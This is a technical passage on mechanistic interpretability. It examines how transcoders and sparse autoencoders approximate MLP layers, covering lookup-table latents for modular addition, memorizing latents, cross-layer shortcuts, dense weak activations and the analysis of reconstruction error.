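sin θ(a + b) = sin θa cos θb + cos θa sin θb

For 6 + 9, the positions are (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.81, −0.59). The first formula gives −0.66 − 0.35, which is −1 up to rounding, and the second gives −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. The point (−1, 0) is at 180 degrees, the position of 5. The same two formulas give the right answer for all 100 pairs of digits. A gated MLP is well suited to computing their four products because each of its neurons multiplies two readings.

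In a transcoder that stores all 100 sums, the latent for 6 + 9 takes the dot product of a's position with the position of 6, does the same for b and 9, and adds the results:

cos θ(a − 6) + cos θ(b − 9)

This sum is 2 for 6 + 9 and at most 1.81 for any other pair of digits, so with a threshold of 1.9 the latent is active only on 6 + 9. Its decoder vector writes the position of 5.

Why wouldn't the transcoder approximate the formula instead? Every position has length 1, so the cosine can be written with two squares:

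cos θ(a + b) = ½ [(cos θa + cos θb)² + (sin θa − sin θb)²] − 1

The sine can be written the same way, with (cos θa + sin θb)² and (sin θa + cos θb)². Six ReLU latents can approximate each of the four squares, which keeps both coordinates within 0.11 of the correct values. Neighbouring digits are 0.62 apart, so this is accurate enough to tell them apart.

| | Circle formula with ReLU hinges | Table |
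|---|---|---|
| Width | 24 | 100 |
| Active latents for 6 + 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Largest error on the ten digits | 0.11 | 0 |

The table needs four times the width, but it has lower reconstruction error and is sparser, which are the two things the training loss measures. Training therefore favors a table when the transcoder has latents to spare.

The table leaves out what the sums have in common. Under the formula, raising a by 1 always turns the answer by 36 degrees. The table has separate latents for 6 + 9 and 7 + 9, and an analyst would have to notice that their decoder vectors are neighbours on a circle. If 7 + 8 never occurs in the training data, the table has no row for it, but the formula still gives the answer.

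The formula and the lookup table also react differently to small changes. When a moves slightly around its circle, the formula moves the answer by the same angle. The latent for 6 + 9 barely reacts, because its reading is at the peak of a cosine, where the slope is zero. Its part of the Jacobian therefore misses the response that makes the computation addition.

Lindsey and colleagues found that, in an 18-layer model, the Jacobians of larger transcoders seemed to match the MLP's less well. This would make sense if larger transcoders use their extra capacity to store more rows of a lookup table, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

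### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama

The clearest evidence that a specific layer in a real model adds with the circle formula comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?". The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary addition, and later layers turn 14 into February. It doesn't use the natural circle of twelve months for the calculation. When Feucht and colleagues copied the internal sum from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February.

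At layer 18, the model represents the sum on six circles, where numbers repeat with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, the one with period 2 shows whether the sum is odd or even, and those with longer periods show roughly where the sum lies. To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues projected each neuron's output vector onto the subspace that carries the sum, and selected the neurons whose projection was more than 0.4 times as long as the full vector. They found 28, about 0.2 percent of the layer. These neurons fall into groups, and each group fires with one of the six periods and writes to the circle with that period.

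Setting the 28 neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent. Setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero cut it only to 86 percent, and most of the additional errors involved two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their selection missed some neurons with long periods.

In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one number with their gate vector and the other with their up vector. One neuron's gate responds to hours divisible by five, and its up reading responds to offsets such as 6 and 11. The neuron multiplies the two readings, so its output resembles a term in the circle formula. The resemblance is looser in plain addition, where all the neurons mix both numbers in both readings. The mechanism may be particular to this model. When Feucht and colleagues changed the sum by moving it around the circles, they had to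 exaggerate the positions tenfold.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then asked what transcoders make of this layer. They applied the same selection rule to three transcoders and found between 48 and 87 latents in each that write to the subspace for the sum. In the one with 87, they sorted the latents by how closely they match a neuron and subtracted their contributions from the MLP's output:

| What they removed | Accuracy on addition |
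|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 latents | 30.6% |
| Only the 63 latents that closely match a neuron | 75.2% |
| Only the other 24 latents | no noticeable change |

Together, the latents capture almost as much of the layer's contribution to addition as the neurons do. Shabalin and Piotrowski credit the 63 neuron-like latents and regard the other 24 as artifacts of incomplete training. The results only partly support this. The 63 are the only group with a clear effect when removed alone, but removing them causes a drop of 19 points, while removing all 87 causes a drop of 64. So the other 24 must matter when the neuron-like latents are gone, perhaps because each group can partly make up for the loss of the other.

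This shows that transcoders don't always turn addition into a table with one latent per sum. Across all pairs of numbers from 1 to 99, the activations of the 63 latents followed the periodic patterns of their neurons, with an average correlation of 0.78. But Lindsey and colleagues' latents came from other models and other transcoders, so both findings can be right.

The two kinds of latent may also be similar, because the same encoder can produce a row in a table or a rough copy of a neuron, depending on its bias or threshold. Suppose a neuron's gate reads cos θ(a − 6) and its up vector reads cos θ(b − 9). A latent that matches the neuron reads the sum of the two, as does the table latent for 6 + 9. With a threshold of 1.9, it is active only on that pair. With a threshold of 1.5, it is active on nine neighbouring pairs.

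The removal experiment shows that the latents write the right information to the right subspace on ordinary sums. A perfect lookup table would also pass this test, so the experiment doesn't show that the transcoder adds the way the layer does. To tell whether it does, one would have to place a number between two digits on the circle and compare the transcoder's response with the MLP's.

### How a sparsity penalty creates a table

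In a language model, nobody can be sure which mechanism is the true one. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, avoids this problem with a layer whose mechanism is known exactly. It replaces each entry of its input by its absolute value:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

In the training data, each entry is zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data easily learns the right solution, which uses one latent for each entry's positive values and another for its negative values.

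Olah then made one input much more common than the rest. This point, p, has a 1 in its first three entries and 0 everywhere else. When p made up 5 percent of the data, the transcoder learned an additional latent that adds

p × ReLU(λ p · x − b)

to the output. The latent recognizes p and writes out p. The original layer has no special treatment for p, so the transcoder has memorized something that the layer did not.

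The reason is sparsity. The correct solution needs three active latents on p, and the memorizing latent needs one. For example, with λ = 1 and b = 2, its activation on p is 3 − 2 = 1, which gives the right output. The three ordinary latents then have to stay off on p, and in Olah's transcoder their encoder vectors had rotated to make this happen. In a simple version of this, which ignores negative entries, the latent for x_1 could read x_1 − 0.6x_2 − 0.6x_3 instead of x_1, and likewise for the other two. On p, each of these readings is −0.2. The transcoder then behaves as follows:

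| First three entries of the input | Correct output | Output with the memorizing latent | Active latents, correct solution | Active latents, memorizing solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1), the repeated point | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | 3 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0.44, 0.12, 0) | 2 | 2 |

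The transcoder is right on the repeated point and on inputs where one of the three entries is positive and the other two are zero. The errors in the table occur on the last two inputs, which are rare when the data are sparse. Negative entries cause further errors in this simple version, which is only a sketch of what Olah's transcoder learned. For (−0.8, 0, 0), it outputs (0.8, 0.48, 0.48) instead of (0.8, 0, 0). Memorizing p means two fewer latents are active each time p occurs, so the total reduction in the sparsity penalty is proportional to how often p occurs times the penalty's strength. Olah varied both and found that their product determines whether a memorizing latent appears.

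Many passages in internet text recur word for word, so the conditions for this failure may well be common. But Olah describes the note as preliminary and asks readers to hold all its claims with low confidence. He also points out that a transcoder replaces one layer at a time and has to match each layer's output, which leaves it less freedom to stray than if it had to match only the model's final answer.

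### Matching the Jacobian

The memorizing latent is visible in the Jacobian. At p, raising any of the first three inputs to the original layer raises only the matching output, so the Jacobian for those entries has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With the memorizing latent from the example, raising any of the three inputs raises all three outputs, so all nine entries are 1.

Olah therefore added a penalty on the squared difference between the two Jacobians. Computing them in full would be very expensive in a large model, but multiplying their difference by random vectors v gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant factor:

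‖(J_MLP − J_T) v‖²

In the example, the difference has six off-diagonal entries of size 1, so the full penalty is 6. If the entries of v are randomly 1 or −1, the estimate is 12 when all three signs agree and 4 when they don't. The signs agree a quarter of the time, so the average is (12 + 3 × 4)/4 = 6.

With this penalty, the memorizing latent disappeared, although the latents for the three entries stayed slightly rotated. But a transcoder can satisfy the penalty in an unintended way, by using latents that barely activate. A latent with large weights and a very negative bias can have an activation of, say, 0.01 and still contribute a large slope to the Jacobian. A sparsity penalty based on the size of activations is tiny for such a latent, while one that counts active latents treats it like any other. Olah found that moving closer to a count helped a good deal. He also suggests penalizing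 each latent's contribution to the Jacobian, but has not tested this.

Even without cheating, a perfect match may not be desirable. If a layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, Olah expects one large singular value for that feature and nine small ones for the others. The small ones are side effects of superposition, and a readable replacement should probably leave them out.

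Olah distinguishes unfaithful mechanisms from ones that are merely more complicated than necessary. When a transcoder accurately represents a model's curved or multi-dimensional feature with many separate latents, he thinks the main problem is that the result is harder to understand. A table of sums could be either kind of mechanism. It would be a clumsy but accurate description of the circle if it had enough latents for positions between the digits, but if it has rows only for the sums in the training data, it makes wrong predictions about everything in between.

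### Tables that skip a layer

Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom than the transcoders in Olah's toy model, because a latent in an early layer can write directly to the outputs of later MLPs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, by Lange and colleagues (2026), shows what this can lead to. They built a two-layer network that takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes

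(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer computes the two XORs with four neurons, and the second combines them with one. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any latents in the second. It had eight working latents in the first layer. Four of them each recognized one of the four inputs for which the formula is true and wrote out the final answer directly. Ordinary transcoders, one per layer, learned the two steps correctly.

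The sparsity penalty explains the difference. Once a latent in the first layer is active, letting it write to another layer adds little to the penalty. With the usual penalty, a latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers adds their combined length, √2 or about 1.41, while two separate latents would add 2. A penalty that only counts active latents doesn't increase when an active latent writes a second vector.

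In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones. Ordinary transcoders trained the same way had no such imbalance. Shabalin and Piotrowski report a related pattern in two other models, where the latents that write most to later layers tend to be least like any neuron.

The choice of transcoder can change the explanation of how a model produces a memorized text. The MIT License, a standard software licence, contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Ordinary transcoders for Gemma 2 2B had latents for lists of present-tense verbs, and these latents helped predict "sell". Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling", and a similar intervention worked on an invented licence that the model could not have memorized. This suggests that the model applies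 general grammar and adds a memorized correction. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these latents, and its graph looked like a direct lookup from the words of the licence.

The interventions support the account that includes grammar, but Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the true mechanism is unknown and that the cross-layer transcoder's account might be the faithful one. In a discussion of the work, one of them also mentioned that cross-layer transcoders do badly on memorized sequences. If these transcoders tend to learn lookup tables, such sequences should be the easiest inputs, and the team had no explanation for the failure.

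## Dense low-magnitude computation

An MLP layer can build part of its output from thousands of neurons that each respond weakly to almost every input, unlike the rows of a lookup table, which respond strongly to a few. Each neuron's contribution is negligible, but their sum may not be, and a transcoder with a few dozen active latents cannot represent that sum efficiently.

### How small contributions add up

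Leaving out the bias, the output of an MLP layer is a sum over its neurons,

y = Σ a_i w_i

where a_i is the activation of neuron i and w_i is its output vector. Set aside the k largest terms and call the sum of the others r. The layer does dense low-magnitude computation if, on most tokens, every term in r is small compared with y but r as a whole is not.

The length of r depends on how closely the directions of its terms agree. If r is the sum of 10,000 terms of length 0.01 with random directions, the squared lengths add up to 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, so r has a length of about 1. If the terms all point in the same direction, the lengths themselves add up to 100. Even an average cosine of 0.01 between the terms gives r a length of about 10.

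When the neurons' outputs are aligned, a transcoder can have an easy task, because it can write the whole sum with a single decoder vector instead of copying each neuron separately. This requires that one or two linear projections of the input predict the sum's size. Random output directions are much harder, because the sum points in a different direction on every token and no small set of decoder vectors covers all those directions.

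### Why sparse training drops them

Suppose a transcoder had a separate latent for each of the 10,000 terms, with decoder vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. For a term of length c, training with the usual penalty would choose the activation z that minimizes

(c − z)² + λz

The minimum is at z = c − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.1, a term of length 1 shrinks to 0.95, while the terms of length 0.01 all disappear, although their sum is as long as the large term. Representing the small terms in full would remove the same squared error as representing the large term in full, but the penalty would be 10 instead of 0.1.

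A penalty on the number of active latents is even larger, since it counts 10,000 latents instead of one. TopK with k = 50 would keep 0.5 percent of the squared length of the small terms, and less if larger terms took up the 50 places.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses a similar model to argue that sparsity suppresses variation within reasoning text. In the model, an activation consists of a stable component of size a and random variation of total size b, spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, so each direction gets about b/√(k − 1). With a = b = 1 and 10,000 directions, each gets about 0.01. A threshold of 0.05 then preserves the stable component and removes practically all the variation, which makes up half the activation's squared length.

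### Signal, interference and a constant

Weak activations can add up to a sizeable vector for at least three reasons:

- The sum may be a signal that later layers use, as in Newgas's toy networks, whose readout averages out the neurons' noise. Averaging over 50 randomly chosen neurons instead of 1,000 would make the noise about 4.5 times as large.
- It may be interference from superposition. A neuron that serves several features writes a little of each one's output when only one of them is present, and later layers have no use for the surplus.
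- It may be constant or linear. Weak activations need not average to zero, so their sum can contain a fixed vector, which a transcoder's output bias can supply. Another part may be a linear function of the layer's input, which a skip path can supply.

The constant and linear parts are easy to separate from the rest:

r(x) = r̄ + L(x − x̄) + n(x)

Here r̄ and x̄ are averages over many tokens, L is the best linear fit, and n is the remainder. Only n is a serious problem for a skip transcoder. It can contain both signal and interference, and measuring its size isn't enough to distinguish them. One test would be to replace n on each token with n from another token. Predictions should get worse if the model uses n, and change little if n is interference that later layers ignore.

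Research on making language models faster gives some idea of how much of weak activations' contribution is constant. In *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) set the smallest inputs to a model's linear layers to zero and trained one fixed vector per layer to compensate. Zeroing half the inputs raised the perplexity of Llama 3 8B from 6.75 to 8.34. The fixed vectors lowered it to 7.83 when trained on the same text collection used for the test, and to 7.95 when trained on a different one. With the different collection, then, a constant reversed about a quarter of the increase. In Mistral 7B, it reversed only about an eighth. These experiments zeroed inputs throughout the model, not just MLP neurons, but they suggest that most of what weak activations contribute changes with the input.

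In *R-Sparse*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) rounded up to 90 percent of the values in Llama 2 7B to a couple of fixed levels instead of zero, which recovered most of the lost accuracy on two question-answering tests. The exact sizes of these values therefore matter little, but the level each one is rounded to still depends on the token. The resulting contributions also occupy a limited space. Across 2,000 tokens, 4,000 such vectors had a stable rank of about 400. (The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value.) That is low for a residual stream with 4,096 entries, but far more than a few dozen decoder vectors can span on one token.

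### Olah's argument about small singular values

If the weak part of a layer's computation is mostly interference, a readable replacement should leave it out. This is why Olah would not try to match the long tail of small singular values in the Jacobian. His argument rests on four premises, some of them implicit:

1. The layer spreads each feature over several neurons, and each of these neurons also serves other features.
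2. Only a few features are active on a given token.
3. The neurons of an active feature reinforce one another in that feature's directions. Their other parts point in different directions, so they produce only small singular values.
4. The small responses do nothing that the model needs.

The third premise is easy to check in an idealized case. Let ten active neurons share one feature. Neuron i has the encoder vector f + n_i and the output vector g + m_i, where f and g belong to the shared feature and n_i and m_i serve other features. All these parts have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The Jacobian is

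J = Σ (g + m_i)(f + n_i)ᵀ

An input change along the sum of the ten encoders moves all ten neurons in the same direction, and J scales it by 11. A change along n_1 − n_2 raises one neuron and lowers another, and J scales it by 1. J therefore has one singular value of 11 and nine of 1, as Olah describes. The nine small ones account for 7 percent of the sum of squares, so a replacement that keeps only the large one has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with J.

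The tail can be much larger if the neurons do more for other features. When the parts that serve those features are three times as long, one singular value is 19 and nine are 9. The tail then holds 67 percent of the sum of squares, and the same replacement reaches a cosine of only 0.58. So if Olah is right, a low cosine with the true Jacobian doesn't prove that a transcoder is unfaithful. The cosine of about 0.3 for the transcoder on Gemma 3 4B could partly reflect interference that a transcoder shouldn't reproduce.

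But a small singular value can come from other sources. A layer that copies 100 numbers has 100 equal singular values, none of which is an artifact, and a weak but real response looks the same in the spectrum as a side effect. Newgas's networks are also a reason to doubt the fourth premise, because many small contributions in them make each answer more accurate. They are limited evidence, though, since they had a very large readout that could make use of every neuron.

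A singular value also measures only how strongly the layer amplifies a change in a given direction, not how large changes in that direction usually are. If the input varies by 50 in a direction with a singular value of 0.1, the output moves by 5, whereas a variation of 1 in a direction with a singular value of 2 moves it by 2. Matching only the largest singular values would then miss the larger movement.

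Whether the model needs the small responses also depends on how later layers use them. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) computes an averaged Jacobian from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B to later activity and finds that its singular values fall quickly, so many directions have little effect on the output. This supports Olah, since an MLP can write a good deal into those directions without changing any prediction. But the paper tries cutoffs that count between 768 and 1,792 of the 2,304 directions as important, and even 768 is far more than a typical L0. Averaging also hides directions that raise an output on some tokens and lower it on others.

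*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) avoids the averaging problem by computing the Jacobian from the middle block to the last separately for individual tokens, in four models. But it compares only the top 100 singular values of these Jacobians, because the smaller ones may be noise. Neither paper measures the Jacobian of a single MLP. A direct test of the fourth premise would multiply an MLP's Jacobian by that of all the later layers and check whether the MLP's small responses are still small in the product.

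Olah offers the argument as an intuition and reports no measured spectrum to support it. The first three premises make it plausible that some of the tail is interference. The conclusion that the tail can be ignored depends on the fourth premise, which requires evidence about predictions.

### Keeping only the strongest neurons

A simple way to test whether weak activations matter is to remove them and see how the model's predictions change. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski et al., 2025) does this for Gemma 3, Llama and Qwen models. It defines critical sparsity as the largest share of activations one can set to zero while keeping at least 99 percent of the model's accuracy on a set of tasks. Among the parts of a gated MLP, the neuron activations tolerated the most zeros, and larger models generally tolerated more than smaller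 ones. The limit varied considerably from task to task, so an average can hide a task that depends on weaker activations.

Keeping only as many neurons as a transcoder has active features (its L0) is a much more severe cut than these. Suppose the activations of a layer with 10,240 neurons follow a Laplace distribution, which roughly fits the measurements in Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B. The strongest 30 percent of neurons account for about 88 percent of the sum of squared activations, but the strongest 50 neurons account for only about 10 percent.

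In Gemma 3 4B, which has layers of this size, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest activations on each token, typically around 50, and left the output vectors unchanged. The FVU was above 1, worse than always writing the layer's average output, and the KL divergence was high.

The extra normalization after each MLP in Gemma 3 probably explains why the FVU was so high. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest this cause without working it out, but geometry shows how it could happen. Removing most neurons shortens the output vector, and normalization then scales it back to its usual length, including any component in the wrong direction. The squared distance between two vectors of length L with cosine c is 2L²(1 − c), which exceeds L² when c is below 0.5. If the average output is near zero, the FVU is then above 1.

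They next trained corrections to the pruned output. The simplest multiplies it by a matrix, initialized to the identity, and adds a bias. The second adds a skip path from the layer's input, and the third also adds a rank-1 map for each active neuron.

| Replacement for the MLP | FVU | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest neurons, no training | above 1 | high |
| With one trained linear map | still higher than for transcoders | lower than for transcoders |
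| With a skip path as well | lower than with the map alone | no improvement |
| With rank-1 maps as well | the same or slightly lower | no improvement |

The pattern was similar in the Llama and Qwen models they tested.

The trained map receives only the surviving neurons' outputs. It can rescale and mix them, and it can estimate weak activations as far as the strong ones predict them, but it cannot recover information that only the dropped neurons carried. That information must therefore matter less to next-token predictions than transcoders' errors do. The skip path and rank-1 maps recovered more of the missing variance without improving predictions, which suggests that much of that variance has little effect on them. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves only reconstruction.

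This result is good evidence that Gemma 3 4B's ordinary predictions don't depend on a large computation hidden in its weak activations. It is weaker evidence that transcoders waste their latents, because the comparison favors the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their corrections partly to keep KL divergence low, but only evaluated existing transcoders. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on KL divergence raise the model's loss less at the same L0. They add that training on KL divergence alone can change how the model routes its computation.

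The KL divergence is lower than that of transcoders but still above zero. It is also an average over web text, so it gives little weight to rare situations in which the weak activations might matter more.

Weak signals could also matter over longer stretches of text, because attention can reduce noise by averaging over many tokens. A signal of 0.1 is lost in noise of size 1 on a single token, but averaging over 400 tokens reduces independent noise to 0.05, half the size of the signal. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their corrections on passages of 128 tokens, which allow less averaging. They acknowledge that they don't consider mechanisms that read activations spread over several tokens, and that they have no way to understand diffuse combinations of dozens or hundreds of neurons. Based on informal investigations, they believe weak activations may be at least as interpretable as strong ones.

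### Densely active latents

Some dense signals do appear in trained dictionaries, as latents that are active on a large share of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether such latents are side effects of training, using sparse autoencoders for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. They counted a latent as dense if it was active on more than 10 percent of tokens.

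When the directions that the dense latents span at layer 25 were removed from the model's activations, a new autoencoder trained on what was left learned almost no dense latents. When the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents were removed instead, dense latents appeared as before. The cause of dense latents therefore lies in the activations and not just in the training method.

Dense latents, especially those active on more than 30 percent of tokens, also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder and decoder vectors. A ReLU layer needs such a pair to copy a number that can be positive or negative. Each pair represents one line in the residual stream and uses about one active latent on nearly every token.

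Sun and colleagues identified several things that these latents track:

- Some follow the position of a token in its sentence, paragraph or context.
- In early layers, some distinguish nouns, verbs and other words with content from the rest, with an AUC of about 0.8.
- In the final layer, some promote tokens with a particular initial. One that is active on 16 percent of tokens promotes those that start with R.
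- In middle layers, some seem to mark the current topic, whatever it happens to be. In one text, a pair switched between facts about casinos and the search for a buyer, and in another between healthcare and a press conference.

For the latents that mark topics, Sun and colleagues strengthened one side of a pair and had a language model judge which side the continuation matched. For the pair above, the judge found 4 percent of cases unclear when given examples from the same text and 71 percent when given examples from other texts. The direction's meaning therefore seems to depend on the context, which makes it hard to label from a list of activating examples.

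Another group of latents reads "quiet" directions, which have almost no direct effect on token scores when the model's final matrix computes them from the residual stream. These directions can still regulate the model's confidence. When Sun and colleagues removed one such pair of latents, the model's predictions became more confident, but the effect was much smaller when they held the normalization factor fixed. Lengthening the residual vector in a quiet direction makes normalization shrink its other components, which reduces the differences between token scores. If two tokens' scores differ by 4, for example, the likelier token has a probability of 98.2 percent. When the vector becomes 25 percent longer, the difference falls to 3.2 and the probability to 96.1 percent.

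These latents are dense across tokens, but each pair occupies only one direction, and its activations aren't necessarily weak. They show that models use signals that are present most of the time, but they don't show that thousands of tiny contributions in different directions are useful. If a layer did have such contributions, they could not all become dense latents without using up the L0 budget. The autoencoders also describe the contents of the residual stream, so the results don't show which of these signals an MLP computes.

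Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even when the dense signals are real, their directions may differ from those of the latents, because the same signals can be split in many ways among latents that are nearly always active together. According to Shi and colleagues, TopK autoencoders with many active latents tend towards dense solutions that resemble principal components, the directions of greatest variance. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, however, only one pair of latents closely matched the first principal component, and changing L0 or width neither removed such latents nor added many more.

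Some researchers add a penalty on dense latents when training dictionaries. Sun and colleagues consider this a mistake if the dense signals are real. In a transcoder, such a penalty would presumably push a dense signal into the error term or split it among many sparser latents.

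## What ends up in the error term

A transcoder's error term may contain the products, conjunctions, stored facts and dense sums described so far. It may also consist mostly of something more ordinary, such as latents that a wider transcoder would have learned. We can't distinguish these explanations by the size of the error, but the error should behave differently under each.

| Possible content of the error | What one should then observe |
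|---|---|
| Rare features without a latent | The error shrinks as width grows at a fixed L0, and a second dictionary trained on the error finds readable latents |
| Encoder mistakes | Choosing better activations for the same decoder vectors removes much of the error |
| Shrinkage | The error points along the replacement layer's own output, and rescaling removes it |
| Curved or multidimensional features | The error shrinks slowly with width, as more latents cover the curve |
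| Products and conjunctions | The error depends on two features jointly, in a way that their separate effects don't explain |
| Dense computation | The error shrinks with a higher L0 but hardly with width, and a second sparse dictionary does badly on it |

The explanations for the error overlap. If no latent computes a rare AND, the resulting error involves both a conjunction and a missing latent, and a wider replacement layer could fix it. A one-step encoder may also make mistakes because the right activation depends on several features at once.

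### Predicting an autoencoder's error

The best-known attempt to take an error term apart dates from October 2024 and concerns sparse autoencoders, not transcoders. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of the error a linear map could predict from the activation vector x. They wrote the error as

x − SAE(x) = Bx + n(x)

where B is the best-fitting matrix and n(x) is the remainder, which they call nonlinear error. Bx should pick up missing features. If the autoencoder has no latent for a feature, the feature's whole contribution stays in the error, and a linear map can recover it by reading x along the feature's direction. This works as long as that direction is nearly orthogonal to the others.

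They used public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, fitted B on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. B explained between 15 and 72 percent of the error's variance, depending on the autoencoder. The share was lower for wider autoencoders and for those with more active latents.

The error's squared length was even easier to predict, with a single weighted sum of the entries of x explaining 70 to 95 percent of its variation. One would expect this if the error is a sum of missing features at right angles to one another. For example, if a missing feature has strength 2 whenever it is present, it adds 4 to the squared length on those inputs and 0 on the rest, and a weighted sum can count 4 for each such feature that is present.

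In the middle layers of both Gemma models, wider autoencoders had less linear error at the same L0, but n(x) stayed at roughly the same share of the total variance. In the other layers tested, its share fell somewhat. Large autoencoders also mostly failed on the same tokens as small ones. If the trend in the middle layers continued, extra width would keep adding missing features there but would never remove n(x).

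Engels and colleagues then checked some of the duller explanations:

- **Shrinkage.** The reconstructions were about 10 percent shorter than the activations. If B only corrected this, its predictions would point along x, with a cosine near 1. The actual cosine was about 0.5.
- **Encoder mistakes.** They replaced the encoder with a slower algorithm that searches for good activations on each input, keeping the decoder and L0 fixed. This lowered the FVU by 3 to 5 percent and left n(x) almost unchanged.
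- **Missing features.** They trained a new autoencoder on each part of one autoencoder's error, where the two parts were about equally large. The new one left 59 percent of the variance unexplained on the nonlinear part and 54 percent on the linear part. Its latents were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable on the nonlinear part.

The last result goes in the expected direction, since missing features should be easier for a dictionary to learn. But the gap is small, and both new autoencoders left more than half of the variance unexplained. The linear part evidently contains more than sparse features that lack latents.

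Autoencoders trained on a single domain give some further support to the idea that linearly predictable error contains missing features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B only on clinical text, so that they could use their latents for features of that domain. These autoencoders had less error than general-purpose ones, and less of it was linearly predictable.

### What "nonlinear error" means

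The remainder n(x) is the part of the autoencoder's error, x − SAE(x), that a linear map from x fails to predict. A linear map can predict x perfectly from x, so any failure comes from predicting SAE(x). With a least-squares fit, n(x) is exactly the part of SAE(x) that is not a linear function of x, with its sign reversed. A nonzero remainder therefore does not by itself show that the model contains products or other nonlinear features.

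An ordinary linear feature is enough to produce such an error. Suppose a latent detects one feature perfectly but stays off below a threshold of 0.5:

| Strength of the feature | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

These three errors don't lie on a straight line, so part of the error counts as nonlinear, even though the feature itself is a direction. Any sparse autoencoder has to set weak latents to zero, so sparsity makes some nonlinear error unavoidable.

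Engels and colleagues similarly interpret the error as a sum of missing features, a dense component that no sparse dictionary can learn, and errors the autoencoder introduces by getting its learned latents slightly wrong. To test whether their method can separate these, they used an autoencoder's reconstructions as artificial inputs whose latents they knew, then hid some latents and added noise. Their estimate of the dense component correlated at 0.98 with the noise they had added to the input, and their estimate of the introduced errors correlated at 0.90 with the noise they had added to the output. They therefore suggest that n(x) consists mostly of introduced errors.

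However, the method failed on sums of random vectors, so it depends on the inputs resembling real activations. It is also odd that a better encoder hardly reduced n(x), if n(x) comes mainly from the autoencoder's own mistakes. Perhaps the decoder vectors are slightly wrong too, or a fixed L0 limits how much a better encoder can help.

### What carries over to transcoders

A transcoder has to reproduce MLP(x), which is not a linear function of x. If we try to predict its error linearly from x, the remainder includes both nonlinear computation that the transcoder missed and nonlinearity that the transcoder introduced. The linear part measures how much a skip path could add. The closest available comparison is Paulo and colleagues' skip path, which removed a quarter to a half of the unexplained variance in most layers of Pythia 160M, though they trained it together with the latents.

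One could also predict the transcoder's error from the MLP's output, but this would divide the error differently. Suppose two features are each present on 10 percent of tokens, independently. The MLP writes their AND along a separate output direction, at right angles to everything else, and the transcoder misses it. A linear map from the MLP's input explains only 18 percent of the variance of this error, or 2 percent if each feature is present on 1 percent of tokens. A linear map from the MLP's output explains all of it, because the AND has its own direction there, so this test can't distinguish a missed conjunction from a missed feature.

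We therefore can't tell from Engels and colleagues' percentages how much of a transcoder's error consists of products or conjunctions. Their checks for shrinkage and encoder mistakes would work on transcoders with little change. Large and small transcoders probably fail on the same tokens, but that would have to be measured.

### How much transcoders miss

The largest published transcoders come from Anthropic, where Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with between 300,000 and 10 million latents for an 18-layer model, and with up to 30 million for the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the 18-layer model, the error fell with width while L0 stayed roughly the same, as expected if some of the error came from missing latents. In Haiku, both the error and L0 fell. But the larger transcoders also trained for longer, so width may not account for all of the improvement. The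 largest transcoders left about 11.5 percent of the variance unexplained in the 18-layer model, with 88 active latents, and 21.7 percent in Haiku, with 235 active latents.

The small model kept its top prediction on just half of the test prompts when it ran on transcoder outputs alone, even though the error was only 11.5 percent. This is partly because Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80 percent confident, which excludes the easiest predictions.

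Small errors also accumulate across layers. The model has 17 MLPs. If replacing each one changed the top prediction on 4 percent of prompts, independently of the others, agreement would drop to 0.96^17, or about 50 percent. Real errors are not independent, because each transcoder receives inputs that the earlier ones have distorted.

### Error nodes in attribution graphs

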